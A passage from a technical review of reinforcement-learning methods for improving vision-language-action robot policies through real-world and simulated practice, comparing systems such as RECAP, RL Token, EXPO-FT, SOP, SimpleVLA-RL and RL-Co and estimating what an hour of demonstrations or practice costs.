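| Assembling, labeling and stacking boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after the second round |
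| T-shirt with the collar centered and facing up | About 1,000 in total | 658 in total | 97% success |

Throughput means successes per hour. On the two tasks where throughput more than doubled, the failure rate also fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. After practice, the robots made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

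The T-shirt task best isolates the effect of practice, since nobody corrected the robot. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly added speed. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round before it rose, so a developer who stopped after one round would have judged the method a failure there.

In the collar test, the robot always started with one orange T-shirt lying flat in a position from which its earlier policy often folded it wrongly. Amin and colleagues attribute the 97% to RL without interventions or extra demonstrations, but their appendix lists the 658 corrected attempts shown in the table. The test shows that about 1,700 attempts can remove one specific mistake, but not that the robot could have done so without corrections.

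Amin and colleagues did not expect corrections to be enough either. They note that taking over disturbs the robot's movement and that even experts don't do it consistently. Corrections are good for fixing large mistakes but can't teach a robot to save half a second on each fold.

### RL Token: a small policy beside a frozen model

RECAP needs a long training run on a large model after each batch of attempts. In RL Token, Xu and colleagues at Physical Intelligence wanted the robot to improve within hours, so they trained only small models during practice. Before practice on each task, they recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations and used them to fine-tune π0.6 and train a compressor.

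The model's internal description of a scene is too large for a small network to use, so the compressor's encoder reduces it to one vector, the RL token. A decoder then reconstructs the description from that vector. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, so the vector has to keep most of the information in the description. Xu and colleagues then froze both the model and the compressor.

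During practice, the frozen model proposes a movement ã. A small network called the actor receives the RL token, the position of the robot and the proposal, and outputs its own movement a. A critic of the same size estimates the value Q of that movement. Both start from random weights, and for three of the four tasks they have only two layers of 256 units. Training adjusts the actor to minimize

−Q(x, a) + β × ‖a − ã‖²

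where x is the RL token together with the robot's position. The first term rewards movements that the critic rates highly. The second charges for distance from the proposal, and β sets the price. If changing one of the movement's numbers raises Q at a rate g, the best change is g / 2β, so the actor departs from the model only as far as the critic gives it reason to.

The actor could copy the proposal, especially before the critic had learned anything. To prevent this, the team hid the proposal in half of the training examples. When an operator took over, the operator's movement replaced the proposal in the stored data, so the second term pulled the actor toward that movement.

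### Fewer decisions, and only the hard part

Each task lasts 30 to 120 seconds, but the large model already performed well for most of that time, so Xu and colleagues applied RL only to the critical phase, such as inserting the plug, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds. An operator decided when to switch from the large model to the actor. For autonomous work, a final round of fine-tuning trains the large model to make that switch itself.

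At 50 actions a second, the critical phase still contains 250 to 1,000 steps. The actor outputs 10 actions at a time, so it makes only 25 to 100 decisions. Learning is much faster because the value of a success has to propagate back through fewer decisions. A version that chose one action at a time could not reliably match the model it started from.

After 400 to 1,000 practice attempts per task (15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data without resets), the team ran 50 trials of each critical phase. Screw insertion had the largest reported gain, with success rising from 20% to 65%. The model was already reliable on the Ethernet and charger tasks, and practice made their critical phases two to three times as fast.

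The screw and zip-tie policies succeeded less often on the whole task than in the critical phase alone, because errors in picking things up carried over. Practice still raised success on the whole task by 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie. A developer should therefore test the whole task before trusting a success rate for its hardest few seconds.

Xu and colleagues compared RL Token with four other methods, but only on the Ethernet task. HIL-SERL and Probe-Learn-Distill both failed. Both chose one action at a time, with Probe-Learn-Distill adding a learned correction to each action of a frozen model. HIL-SERL had originally run at 10 actions a second in a limited workspace, so its failure at 50 a second without that workspace limit is weak evidence of how it would do in its original setting. DAgger and DSRL, a method that steers a frozen model by choosing the random numbers it starts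 from, succeeded about as often as RL Token but gained much less speed.

The team tested RL Token on the same task with parts removed or replaced. Performance fell the most when they set β to 0, so that nothing held the actor near the model's proposals. Replacing the RL token with a standard image encoder halved throughput. Hiding the proposal from the actor throughout didn't lower the final result, but the robot learned more slowly and failed more often along the way.

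### Changing what the robot learns from

Three other systems from 2026 share parts of these designs and differ in others.

| System | What practice changes | Human data before practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, by Amin and colleagues | The whole model | Demonstrations of each task, number unpublished | About 600 to 1,900 attempts per task |
| RL Token, by Xu and colleagues | A small actor and critic | 1 to 10 hours per task | 400 to 1,000 attempts per task |
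| *EXPO-FT* | Most of the model, a small editing network and a critic | 10 to 40 demonstrations per task | 14 to 35 minutes of robot data per task |
| *SOP* (2026) | The whole model, shared by all tasks | About 160 hours for all tasks together | 3 hours on 10 robots |
| *BEE* | A small correcting network and a critic | 200 to 900 demonstrations per task | 90 attempts per real task |

In EXPO-FT, the VLA model draws 8 possible chunks of movement, a small network makes a slightly edited copy of each, and the robot carries out whichever of the 16 the critic rates highest. Meanwhile, the VLA model keeps training with its ordinary imitation objective. Imitating the movements the critic picked should gradually improve the model's own proposals. The method also avoids policy gradients through the large model.

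On its eight tasks, average success rose from 20.5 out of 30 trials to 30 out of 30 after an average of 19 minutes of practice. For any one task, 30 successes in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as about 90%, but 240 successes in 240 trials across all eight is stronger evidence. In one task, which closely resembles the charger example, the robot had to plug in a string of lights and was rewarded when they turned on. Success on that task rose from 23 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 after 16 minutes of practice.

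HIL-SERL averaged 5.5 out of 30 on the four tasks where the team tried it. The objects and the robot started in a much wider range of positions than in HIL-SERL's own tests, which made it harder for a policy to learn without a pretrained model. With more practice, HIL-SERL reached 27 out of 30 at picking up a cube but only 13 at a pool shot.

The team also tested EXPO-FT with parts removed, on one or both of two tasks, picking up a cube and flipping a toy egg. Without human corrections, the robot still reached 30 out of 30, but more slowly. It did the same even when the model started without pretraining. With the VLA model frozen, it did not reach 30 out of 30 in the same amount of practice. Pretraining therefore saves time on a narrow task but isn't always essential, while updating the large model can help even within minutes.

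A large model's delay limits all these systems, since generating new chunks more often takes more computing. In EXPO-FT, replanning every 4 or 8 steps worked better than every 16. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) covers RL for models that have to act in real time.

BEE, from the robot maker AgiBot, starts from RL Token's frozen model and changes how the robot uses corrections. An operator who corrects a plug may move one joint the same way every time and another joint differently each time. A separate network learns to predict the person's correction of a given proposal and how much it varies for each joint. The policy then has to keep

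ρ = average over all the movement's numbers of (a − â)² / σ²

below a fixed limit, where â is the predicted corrected movement and σ its predicted spread. In the phone-charging data, the spread differed by a factor of about three between joints. The same deviation therefore counts up to nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the least consistent. Where people vary, the policy is free to follow the critic.

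The table shows success rates in percent, from 60 trials per task. The bowl task is simulated, and each method had 45 attempts there.

| Task | Before practice | RL Token | DSRL | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 58.3 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 21.7 | 13.3 | 85.0 |
| Aligning a cloth on a frame | 36.7 | 73.3 | 31.7 | 90.0 |
| Placing a bowl | 28.3 | 76.7 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
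| Average | 38.8 | 57.5 | 42.1 | 91.2 |

RL Token lowered success on the charger task from 90% to 58%. The BEE team had to write its own version because none was public, and gave it far fewer attempts than the 400 to 1,000 in the original experiments. With about three times as much online data, RL Token reached 96.7% on the charger. The comparison is fair evidence that BEE learns faster from little data, but not that it ends up better. A short practice run can make a good policy worse, so a developer should keep the starting policy until the new one has beaten it.

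### Copying corrections or following the reward

SOP, also from AgiBot, addresses the other drawback of RECAP's design, the wait between collecting an attempt and learning from it. Ten two-armed robots upload their attempts to a shared training server, which sends back new weights within seconds to tens of seconds. Robots switch to the new weights only between attempts. The server gives each group of tasks the same share of every training batch, so a hard group isn't underrepresented when an easy group has many more recordings.

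One policy controlled four robots restocking groceries, three folding T-shirts and three assembling boxes. After three hours, the best version succeeded in 94% of grocery trials, 96% of T-shirt trials and 98% of box trials. That version used HG-DAgger, which imitates operators' corrections and needs no reward, and it did better than RECAP running on the same system.

The gap was largest in groceries, where the robot had to find the right item among hundreds of kinds. The SOP team suggests that a value function struggles to cover so many objects in a short time, while a correction directly shows the robot what to do. Conditioning RECAP on the instruction, so that one model could learn several tasks, seemed to lower scores only slightly. On two grocery tasks, single-task versions reached 86% and 75%, and the shared version reached 80% and 75%, with 50 trials each.

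HG-DAgger did much worse in EXPO-FT, averaging 22.1 out of 30 with the same amount of practice. In BEE, DAgger lowered charger success from 90% to 63%. Both studies chose tasks that depend on fine contact or quick movement, such as inserting a flower stem or hitting a pool ball, where operators' corrections are imprecise. SOP's failures were more often ones a person could easily fix, such as a missed grasp, and its robots received new weights quickly. Corrections therefore seem better when the robot makes obvious mistakes, and a reward seems better when it is nearly right.

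Either kind of practice can improve a policy more than extra demonstrations do. SOP pretrained a policy on half of its data, then tried to improve it on groceries in two ways. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Tests of this kind used up to four robots, so the practice took at most 12 robot-hours, plus the attention of the people who corrected the robots.

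Adding robots shortened training but increased total robot time. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 127 and four took 72. The SOP paper calls this speedup nearly linear, but four robots learned only 2.4 times as fast as one and used about 65% more total robot time. After three hours, four robots had a success rate of 92.5%, against 80.5% for one, probably because their attempts were more varied.

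### Surpassing the demonstrator

The clearest case of a robot outperforming its teachers comes from RL Token's Ethernet task. After practice, half of the policy's insertions were faster than any of the expert teleoperators' demonstrations. Before practice, the model would approach the port, back away, adjust and try again. Afterward, the robot moved in and inserted the connector in one motion. If it missed, it pressed and wiggled the connector until it slid in, which no operator had demonstrated.

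Both reward designs encourage this, because RECAP charges a point for every step and RL Token discounts later successes.

The evidence that practice can make a robot faster than its operators is still narrow. The insertion is a few seconds of one task, and the comparison is with teleoperators, not with people using their hands. RECAP's T-shirt policy came so close to the speed of the expert who had recorded the data that operators found it hard to correct. In EXPO-FT, attempts became shorter during training, but the team did not time its operators. A developer can expect practice to remove hesitation from a movement, but it is much less certain that the robot will beat a good operator over a whole job.

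### Whether practice erodes general ability

The main objection to practice on real robots is that it improves one task at a time. A pretrained model can attempt hundreds of tasks, and a few hundred attempts at plugging in chargers might make it worse at the rest. Neural networks are known to lose old skills when they train only on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The real-robot studies provide little evidence on this. RECAP, RL Token, EXPO-FT and BEE tested their policies on the tasks the robots had practiced. SOP's single policy kept its skill at all three groups of tasks, but it practiced all three throughout. About 70% of the grocery items in its tests had also come up in practice. SOP lists learning new skills without catastrophic forgetting as an open question.

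RECAP limits the loss of general ability by starting every round from the pretrained model instead of the previous round's policy, which prevents small losses from accumulating. RL Token and BEE don't change the large model during practice, but both first fine-tune it on demonstrations of a single task, which may already remove some general ability. Keeping a copy of the original model solves the problem for anyone who can store one specialist per task, but it doesn't help a household robot that needs all the skills in one policy.

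The most direct test comes from simulation. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, had π0.5 practice picking up household objects. They varied the number of practice tasks from 1 to 144, each a particular object in a particular room, and gave the robot 200 attempts at each. The model started at about 30% success. They compared three ways of learning:

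- The model imitates its own successful attempts.
- The model stays frozen, and a critic picks the best of 32 movements it proposes.
- The model itself trains toward movements that the critic rates highly.

After practice on a single task, the policies improved at most modestly in new rooms and got worse at picking up objects they had not practiced on, as the objection predicts. With more practice tasks, the two methods that use a critic improved the policies instead of causing forgetting. These policies beat the starting model by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and 39 points on new objects. Imitating successful attempts led to far smaller gains.

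Practice on one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while practice on many objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. A new object often needs a different grasp, whereas a new room mostly changes what the camera sees.

Practice lowered success on some objects even when the average rose. Success at picking up wine bottles reached 44% after 144 practice tasks when the critic chose among a frozen model's proposals, but only 12%, well below the starting model's rate, when the critic trained the model. Changing the model gave larger gains on objects similar to those in practice, such as forks after spatulas, but sometimes lowered success on others. When policies learned by imitating their own successes on 64 tasks, retraining the whole model lowered success on new objects by 10.6 points, while retraining only the part that generates movements lowered it by 2.2 points.

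All the tasks in this benchmark involve picking something up. When Korniak and colleagues repeated the experiment on the more varied tasks of LIBERO, they saw forgetting but no improvement on tasks outside practice. Their results therefore answer the objection only in part. Practice on many related tasks can make a robot better at others like them, but nobody has shown that a robot can practice with plugs without getting worse at folding laundry. Practice on the 144 tasks also took 28,800 attempts, many times more than any of the real-robot studies used on a task.

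Data from a specialist's practice can be reused to train later models, as with π0.7. Amin and colleagues also describe training a final general model from scratch on the combined data. A developer who wants one policy for many jobs can let specialists practice separately, then train the next general model on their pooled attempts.

Anyone who fine-tunes a shared model directly should measure how much worse it gets at other tasks. The developer can set aside tasks that the robot will not practice and run the old and new policies on them in random order. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 30% to 20% requires about 290 trials per policy. The tests of RL Token, EXPO-FT and BEE used 30 to 60 trials per task.

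## Practicing in simulation

A robot that practices on a real table makes roughly one attempt a minute, and somebody has to stay nearby to help it. In a simulator, the robot and the objects are numbers in a program, so the program can reset the scene by restoring the starting numbers and check for success by comparing the plug's position with the socket's. It can also run many attempts at once. *πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran between 64 and 320 simulated scenes in parallel.

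Simulation still requires someone to build each scene and computers to run the physics, generate the camera images and train the model. The simulated scene also never quite matches the real one.

### What a simulator leaves out

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, built simulated versions of four robot-arm tasks: putting an object in a bowl, pushing a cube of a named color, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer. Setting up the simulator took about one working day in total. They positioned the simulated table, robot and camera to match the real ones, then replayed one teleoperated movement in the simulator and adjusted the simulated joints until the hand stayed within about 2 cm of its real path.

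An error of 2 cm hardly matters for pushing a drawer shut, but it is far too large for plugging in a charger. A policy that uses camera feedback can correct part of the error, but it learned those corrections only on a simulated arm, which responds differently from the real one.

Contact is harder to simulate than position. The simulator treats every object as rigid and approximates its shape with simple convex pieces. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out soft objects, small contacts and variations in friction. The metal contacts in a power socket bend a little as they grip the pins, so a rigid simulation would probably misjudge how hard the robot has to push.

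### SimpleVLA-RL: favoring the attempts that worked

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, started with a version of OpenVLA, an open VLA model that outputs movements as tokens. Training goes like this:

1. The model learns from demonstrations by imitation until it succeeds at least occasionally.
2. Software picks a starting scene, and the model attempts the task there eight times. It draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ. Li and colleagues flattened the probabilities to get more variety. A token that had been ten times as likely as another became about four times as likely.
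3. The simulator scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. Software compares each score r with the others from the same scene: A = (r − average) / standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six succeed, each success gets +0.58 and each failure −1.73.
5. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more probable and the others less probable. A limit removes any benefit from raising a token's probability by more than 28% in one update.

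The comparison in step 4 replaces a critic. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from language model training.

Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including those that produce clumsy movements. Clumsy movements also occur in failed attempts, so their credit averages out, but only over many attempts. If each update uses eight attempts in each of 64 scenes, as the published settings suggest, 300 updates take more than 150,000 attempts. One real robot making an attempt every 47 seconds would need nearly three months. Li and colleagues' training in simulation took one to two days on eight GPUs.

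They tested the method on LIBERO, starting from either one demonstration per task or 50. The table gives success rates in percent.

| LIBERO task group | 1 demonstration | 1, then practice | 50 demonstrations | 50, then practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6 | 98.2 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| Object | 54.9 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| Goal | 59.6 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 99.2 |
| Long | 17.3 | 91.7 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
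| Average | 48.9 | 96.9 | 91.0 | 99.1 |

A model trained on one demonstration and then given practice outperformed a model trained on 50 demonstrations without practice. When both models practiced, the one that started from a single demonstration failed more than five times as often on the longest tasks as the one that started from 50.

The model also learned methods that were not in the demonstrations. Every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot showed the robot grasping and lifting the can, but after practice the robot pushed it across the table. Both methods earned a reward of 1, so a developer who needs the can lifted would have to require lifting in the success check.

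### How much skill practice needs to start

Simulated practice is cheap, but a model still has to succeed at least once to learn from it. Li and colleagues tested this on five two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. Without task demonstrations, the model never succeeded, before or after practice. With 100 demonstrations per task, practice raised average success from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it raised success from 28.2% to 50.4%. The model with 100 demonstrations and practice thus did nearly as well as the one with 1,000 and no practice, but only about half as well as the one with 1,000 and practice.

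The comparison within groups helps explain why practice improves a weak model so little. If all eight attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the software discards it. On the task of picking up two bottles, the model trained on 100 demonstrations started at a 1.2% success rate. If its chances were the same in every scene, only about 9% of its groups would contain a success. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations started at 29.7%, and under the same assumption about 94% of its groups would contain one. Practice raised the first model's success rate to only 4.3% and the second's to 68.3%.

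A pretrained model can help a robot past this stage without demonstrations of the new task. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) trained a fast controller in simulation while a VLA model occasionally suggested a movement. Training encouraged the controller to move in the suggested direction but let it choose the size of the movement, and the suggestions stopped once rewards rose steadily. On several of six tasks, this cut the practice needed by more than half. The VLA model had learned from demonstrations, so the method still relies on earlier recordings.

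### πRL: a probability for models that refine noise

SimpleVLA-RL is a policy-gradient method, so it needs the probability of each action. That probability is hard to get from flow-matching models such as π0 and π0.5, which turn random numbers into a movement in a few steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity v, and the software multiplies v by the step length δ and adds the result to the numbers.

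The starting numbers are the only source of randomness, so they determine the final movement. Calculating how probable a movement is requires tracing it back to its starting numbers and measuring how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around them. If the network spreads a cluster of starting points over twice the range, each resulting movement becomes half as probable. For a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each, the calculation has to track these changes across 350 dimensions. Chen and colleagues note that the calculation is inaccurate when the model takes only a few steps.

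Their solution is to add a little fresh noise at the steps themselves:

new numbers = old numbers + v × δ + σ × ε

where ε is random noise and σ sets its size. Each step now lands somewhere on a bell curve whose center and width the software knows, so its probability follows from a standard formula. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole path from noise to movement, which is enough for a policy-gradient update.

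Suppose one step is centered on 2.0 mm with a σ of 0.5 mm, lands on 2.5 mm, and the attempt succeeds. If training moves the center to 2.2 mm, a 2.5 mm step becomes e^0.32, or 1.38, times as probable. The update uses PPO, which gives no extra credit for raising the probability by more than a factor of 1.2 at a time. PPO needs fresh attempts, which a simulator can easily supply.

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of adding noise. In Flow-Noise, a small network learns how much to add. Flow-SDE adds a fixed amount and corrects the velocity so that, in theory, the noise leaves the overall distribution of movements unchanged. With few steps, the correction is inexact. On one group of LIBERO tasks, π0 started with a success rate of about 65% without noise, but noise cut this to 56% with four steps and to 9% with one. Both versions stop adding noise once training ends.

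The team froze the image-and-language part of each model and trained only the part that produces movements. The table gives success rates in percent before and after practice with Flow-SDE. Flow-Noise did about as well.

| Benchmark | What the robot has to do | π0 before | π0 after | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 40 household tasks | 57.6 | 96.1 | 77.1 | 97.9 |
| ManiSkill | Pick and place, 4,352 combinations | 38.4 | 78.8 | 40.1 | 90.9 |
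| MetaWorld | 50 different skills | 50.8 | 78.1 | 43.8 | 70.7 |
| CALVIN | Five tasks in a row | 57.5 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 87.0 |

On LIBERO, π0.5 started from 40 demonstrations, one per task. After practice, it slightly exceeded the 96.9% success rate of a version that had imitated the full set of 1,692 demonstrations.

Practice also helped in unfamiliar scenes, but not on unfamiliar tasks. When the model practiced 45 MetaWorld tasks, its success on five others went up and down without lasting improvement. SimpleVLA-RL did improve on tasks left out of practice, but these closely resembled the practiced ones, such as putting a different grocery item in the same basket.

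### RL-Co: keeping the policy tied to real recordings

A policy that practices only in simulation can drift toward behavior that works there but may fail on a real robot. Shi and colleagues designed RL-Co to prevent this by using a small number of real demonstrations twice.

They first recorded 20 to 50 real demonstrations for each of their four tasks and replayed them in the simulator. Software varied these replays to generate 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, and the model learned by imitation from the real and simulated recordings together. It then practiced in the simulator with PPO, while every update also included an imitation term:

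total loss = RL loss + β × imitation loss on the real demonstrations

The second term penalizes the model if it gets worse at reproducing the real recordings. β sets the strength of the penalty.

The team tested two models on the real robot, with 20 to 64 trials per task. The table gives average success in percent.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1 | 26.7 |
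| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| The same, then practice in simulation | 64.0 | 66.1 |

Practice therefore raised success by 20 percentage points or more over simulated demonstrations alone. For π0.5, about two thirds of the gain came from one task, opening the drawer, where success rose from 10% to 65%. The gain at putting objects in a bowl, from 68.8% to 81.3%, is small enough that it could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also tried a harder task, lowering a 2 cm peg into a 2.25 cm hole, where practice raised success only from 32.5% to 42.5%.

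On the drawer task, better simulated demonstrations did not replace practice. The team recorded a policy trained by RL, then trained π0.5 to imitate those recordings alongside the real demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 65% for RL-Co.

The real demonstrations were just as necessary. When the team removed them from both stages, π0.5 put objects in the bowl in 6.3% of real trials, compared with 81.3% for the full method. A common way to prepare a policy for real images is to train it with many random tabletop and background textures in the simulator. Without real data, this gave a success rate of only 10.9%.

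### Video models as simulators

A learned world model replaces some or all of the hand-built simulator with a network trained on video. The network takes the current camera image and the robot's movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images, a separate judge scores the generated attempt, and RL proceeds as usual. The images can look much more like the real room than a hand-built simulator's, because the network trains on recordings made there.

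The network can also be wrong about physics. It might show a gripper lifting a bottle that a real gripper would have knocked over, and RL would then reinforce the bad grasp, much as it exploits a faulty judge. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by starting short generated attempts from recorded moments partway through a task, so errors have less time to build up.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, measured the benefit on a humanoid robot that walked to a table or platform and moved bottles or a basket. The robot's policy had learned from simulated demonstrations and averaged 23.3% success over three tasks. After 480 generated attempts per task, which took about 12 hours on eight GPUs, its average rose to 75.0%. Practice in an ordinary simulator, even one built from images of the real room, lowered success to 10%.

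The team also applied RL directly to real data, which reached 48.3%. That version used only the 20 recorded attempts per task that the team had used to adapt the video model, and it gathered no new ones. The comparison shows that a video model can get more out of a few real recordings than RL applied to them directly, but not that generated practice is better than practice on the robot.

### What carried over to real robots

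Practicing in simulation doesn't always raise success on real robots. In *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a robot closed a drawer in 8 of 10 real trials both before and after practicing in simulation, although it moved more directly afterward. The table compares this with the other real-robot results, with average success in percent.

| System | Real tasks | Before simulated practice | After | Real demonstrations per task |
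|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL, by Li and colleagues | 4 | 17.5 | 38.5 | None |
| πRL, by Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 40 | None |
| RL-Co with π0.5, by Shi and colleagues | 4 | 45.9 | 66.1 | 20 to 50 |
| *RLinf-VLA* | 1 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| WEVO, by Chen and colleagues | 3 | 23.3 | 75.0 | None, but 20 recorded attempts |

The scores near 100% all come from benchmarks, where the robot practices and is tested in the same simulator. On real robots, SimpleVLA-RL and RL-Co gained about 20 points on average and still failed in a third or more of attempts. SimpleVLA-RL ran 200 real trials, so its gain is unlikely to be luck, but success remained at 10% for placing a cup and 14% for picking up a bottle, which falls over if the arm is misaligned. Practice on the real robot removed every failure in EXPO-FT's tests. Simulation currently looks more useful for improving a weak policy until real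 practice is quick than for removing its last failures.

A developer also can't rely on the simulator's score to decide when to stop training. In two of RL-Co's tasks, real success generally rose along with simulated success. But as WEVO's policy improved on the real robot, its success in the ordinary simulator stayed level on two tasks and fell on the third. Testing a few intermediate versions on the real robot would reveal such a mismatch.

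The savings in demonstrations are also largest on benchmarks, where SimpleVLA-RL saved 49 out of 50 on LIBERO. The clearest saving on a real robot comes from opening the drawer, where RL-Co did better with 20 real demonstrations than imitation did with 200. Recording 200 took about two working days, so skipping 180 saved about 1.8 days. However, the team spent a day setting up the simulator and used about 11 hours of unattended computing, so the saving on a single task is less than a day of human work. Four tasks shared the simulator, so the setup takes a quarter of a day per task, and the saving on a task like the drawer rises to about a day and a half.

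## Pricing demonstrations against practice

Quoted prices for an hour of robot demonstrations in 2026 range from about $70 in China to $1,000 in California. Wages explain only part of the difference. The cost of a demonstration hour also depends on how much of a paid shift produces usable recordings, and the cost of a practice hour depends on how many robots one person can watch.

### What an hour of demonstrations costs

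Operator pay is the easiest cost to find. Figure AI's *Humanoid Robot Operator* (2026), a Los Angeles job advertisement, offers $54,080 to $62,400 a year, or $26 to $30 an hour for a 40-hour week. The website Live in the Future lists $22 to $31 an hour at 1X, another humanoid robot maker. It also cites official figures showing that US production workers in manufacturing earned an average of $30.19 an hour in May 2026. Teaching a robot factory work therefore costs about as much per hour in wages as paying a person to do it. Payroll taxes, benefits and management might add 40%, bringing $28 an hour to about $40.

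Chinese wages are far lower. Collectors interviewed in 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (October 2026) earned 100 to 150 yuan a day, or about $14 to $21 at 7 yuan to the dollar. Some employers need two people per robot. ResumeGeni's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026), a San Francisco job listing, describes an operator working with an observer who resets the scene, with the two swapping roles during the shift.

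A robot loses value even when nobody is using it. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 issue of the newsletter Inside China's Machine, starts from 308,100 yuan, the average price the Chinese company Leju charged for a humanoid in 2025. Spread over three years, that is 281 yuan a day, or about $5 an hour if the robot works eight hours a day. Floor space, cameras, spare grippers and repairs might double this to $10, but that is an assumption, not a published figure.

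钛媒体's *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？* (September 2026) estimates that a professional operator gets two or three hours of usable recordings from an eight-hour shift, with the rest taken up by resets, breaks, faults and failed attempts. In Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, an operator at the data company Encord has a robot pour the same cup of coffee hundreds of times a day. He tips the coffee back into the pot by hand after each pour and deletes the recording if the robot spills. One Chinese vendor told 钛媒体 that at least one in every three or four of its recordings is valid, which is relatively efficient for the industry.

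If w is the hourly cost of the operator, r the hourly cost of the robot and its workspace, and u the fraction of paid time that becomes usable recording, then

cost of a usable demonstration hour = (w + r) / u

With w at $40 and r at $10, the result depends mostly on u.

| Usable recording in an eight-hour shift | u | Cost per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.375 | $133 |
| 2 hours | 0.25 | $200 |
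| 36 minutes | 0.075 | $667 |
| 6.6 minutes | 0.014 | $3,600 |

The last two rows use the newsletter's estimates of output at robot maker AgiBot's data factory. A reporter saw one station there record about 200 clips in a day, or 36 minutes at 10.7 seconds each. The average across the factory's roughly 100 robots is only 6.6 minutes a day, because some are broken, idle or waiting for a new scene. The newsletter estimates that, at Chinese wages, a usable hour costs 740 to 890 yuan at the busy station's rate and 3,990 to 4,800 yuan at the factory average. The data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so the factory may be selling below cost. These figures come from press visits to a single company, and the estimated costs would be lower if AgiBot had recorded more than it disclosed.

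Clip length probably explains some of the gap between 36 minutes and two or three hours. If every 10-second clip needs a 30-second reset, u can't exceed 0.25 even if nothing goes wrong. With longer tasks, more of the shift goes to recording.

RT-1's dataset resembles the last row. Based on AgiBot's average clip length, the newsletter estimates that the dataset's 130,000 demonstrations total about 390 hours. If all 13 robots had a full-time operator for the whole 17 months, the project used about 37,000 paid hours, and u was about 1%. At $50 an hour for operator and robot, those hours would cost about $1.9 million today. Google hasn't published how many hours the robots ran, so the true cost could be much lower.

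### The cost of processing

Recordings also need checking and labeling, and for video of people this can cost more than the filming. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports that an unnamed industry expert told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training.

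Wages support the first figure. One collector who wore a headset and held a gripper in each hand earned 120 yuan a day and had to produce at least three valid hours, so labor came to at most 40 yuan per hour of data. That leaves 60 yuan for equipment and supervision. People who film at home earn less. A report in Scroll describes a woman in her fifties who films her chores for 20 yuan, or $3, an hour. 易 (2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* that one platform also starts at 20 yuan but pays only for valid hours, and that collectors can rent the camera for 19 to 39 yuan a day. Three valid hours at that rate would leave a renter with 21 to 41 yuan.

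The processing figure is harder to reconcile with market prices. 易 reports that data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, which wouldn't cover 500 yuan of processing. The expert may have meant tailored orders, in which the buyer specifies the lighting, background and movements. Exclusive rights can prevent the vendor from reselling such footage, so one customer has to cover the whole cost.

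An hour of fully processed human video costs 600 to 800 yuan (about $85 to $115), about as much as an hour of teleoperation in China. Human video is therefore cheap in bulk only if software does most of the processing.

Teleoperated recordings need less work because the robot logs its own movements. Someone still has to check that the task succeeded, nothing blocked the camera and the images match the commands. If u is 0.3 and checking adds $33, a US team pays $167 + $33 = $200 per usable hour. Encord's price of up to $1,000 also has to cover its facility, overhead and profit.

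### What an hour of practice costs

During practice, the robot moves by itself, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP still relies on people for rewards, corrections and resets. If s is the share of one person's time that each robot needs, then

cost of a practice hour = r + s × w

With the same w and r, practice costs $50 per robot-hour when each robot has its own supervisor (s = 1) and $20 when one supervisor looks after four robots (s = 0.25). With two people for twelve robots, as in HELP, it costs about $17. Supervisors who only reset scenes may also earn less than operators. *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* (Compton, 2026) describes a job running robots on outdoor test routes, with no robotics experience required.

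Having one person supervise several robots saves much less where wages are low. With w at $3.60, a typical Chinese rate, going from one robot per person to four lowers the cost of a practice hour from $13.60 to $10.90, or 20%. At US wages, the same change saves 60%. Overnight practice lowers the hourly cost in both countries because it spreads the cost of the robot over more hours.

Multiplying a published trial count by the time limit per attempt gives the maximum robot-hours. For example, a round of RECAP's box assembly had 960 attempts of at most 600 seconds each, or at most 160 robot-hours. The table applies the same calculation to the other RECAP tasks.

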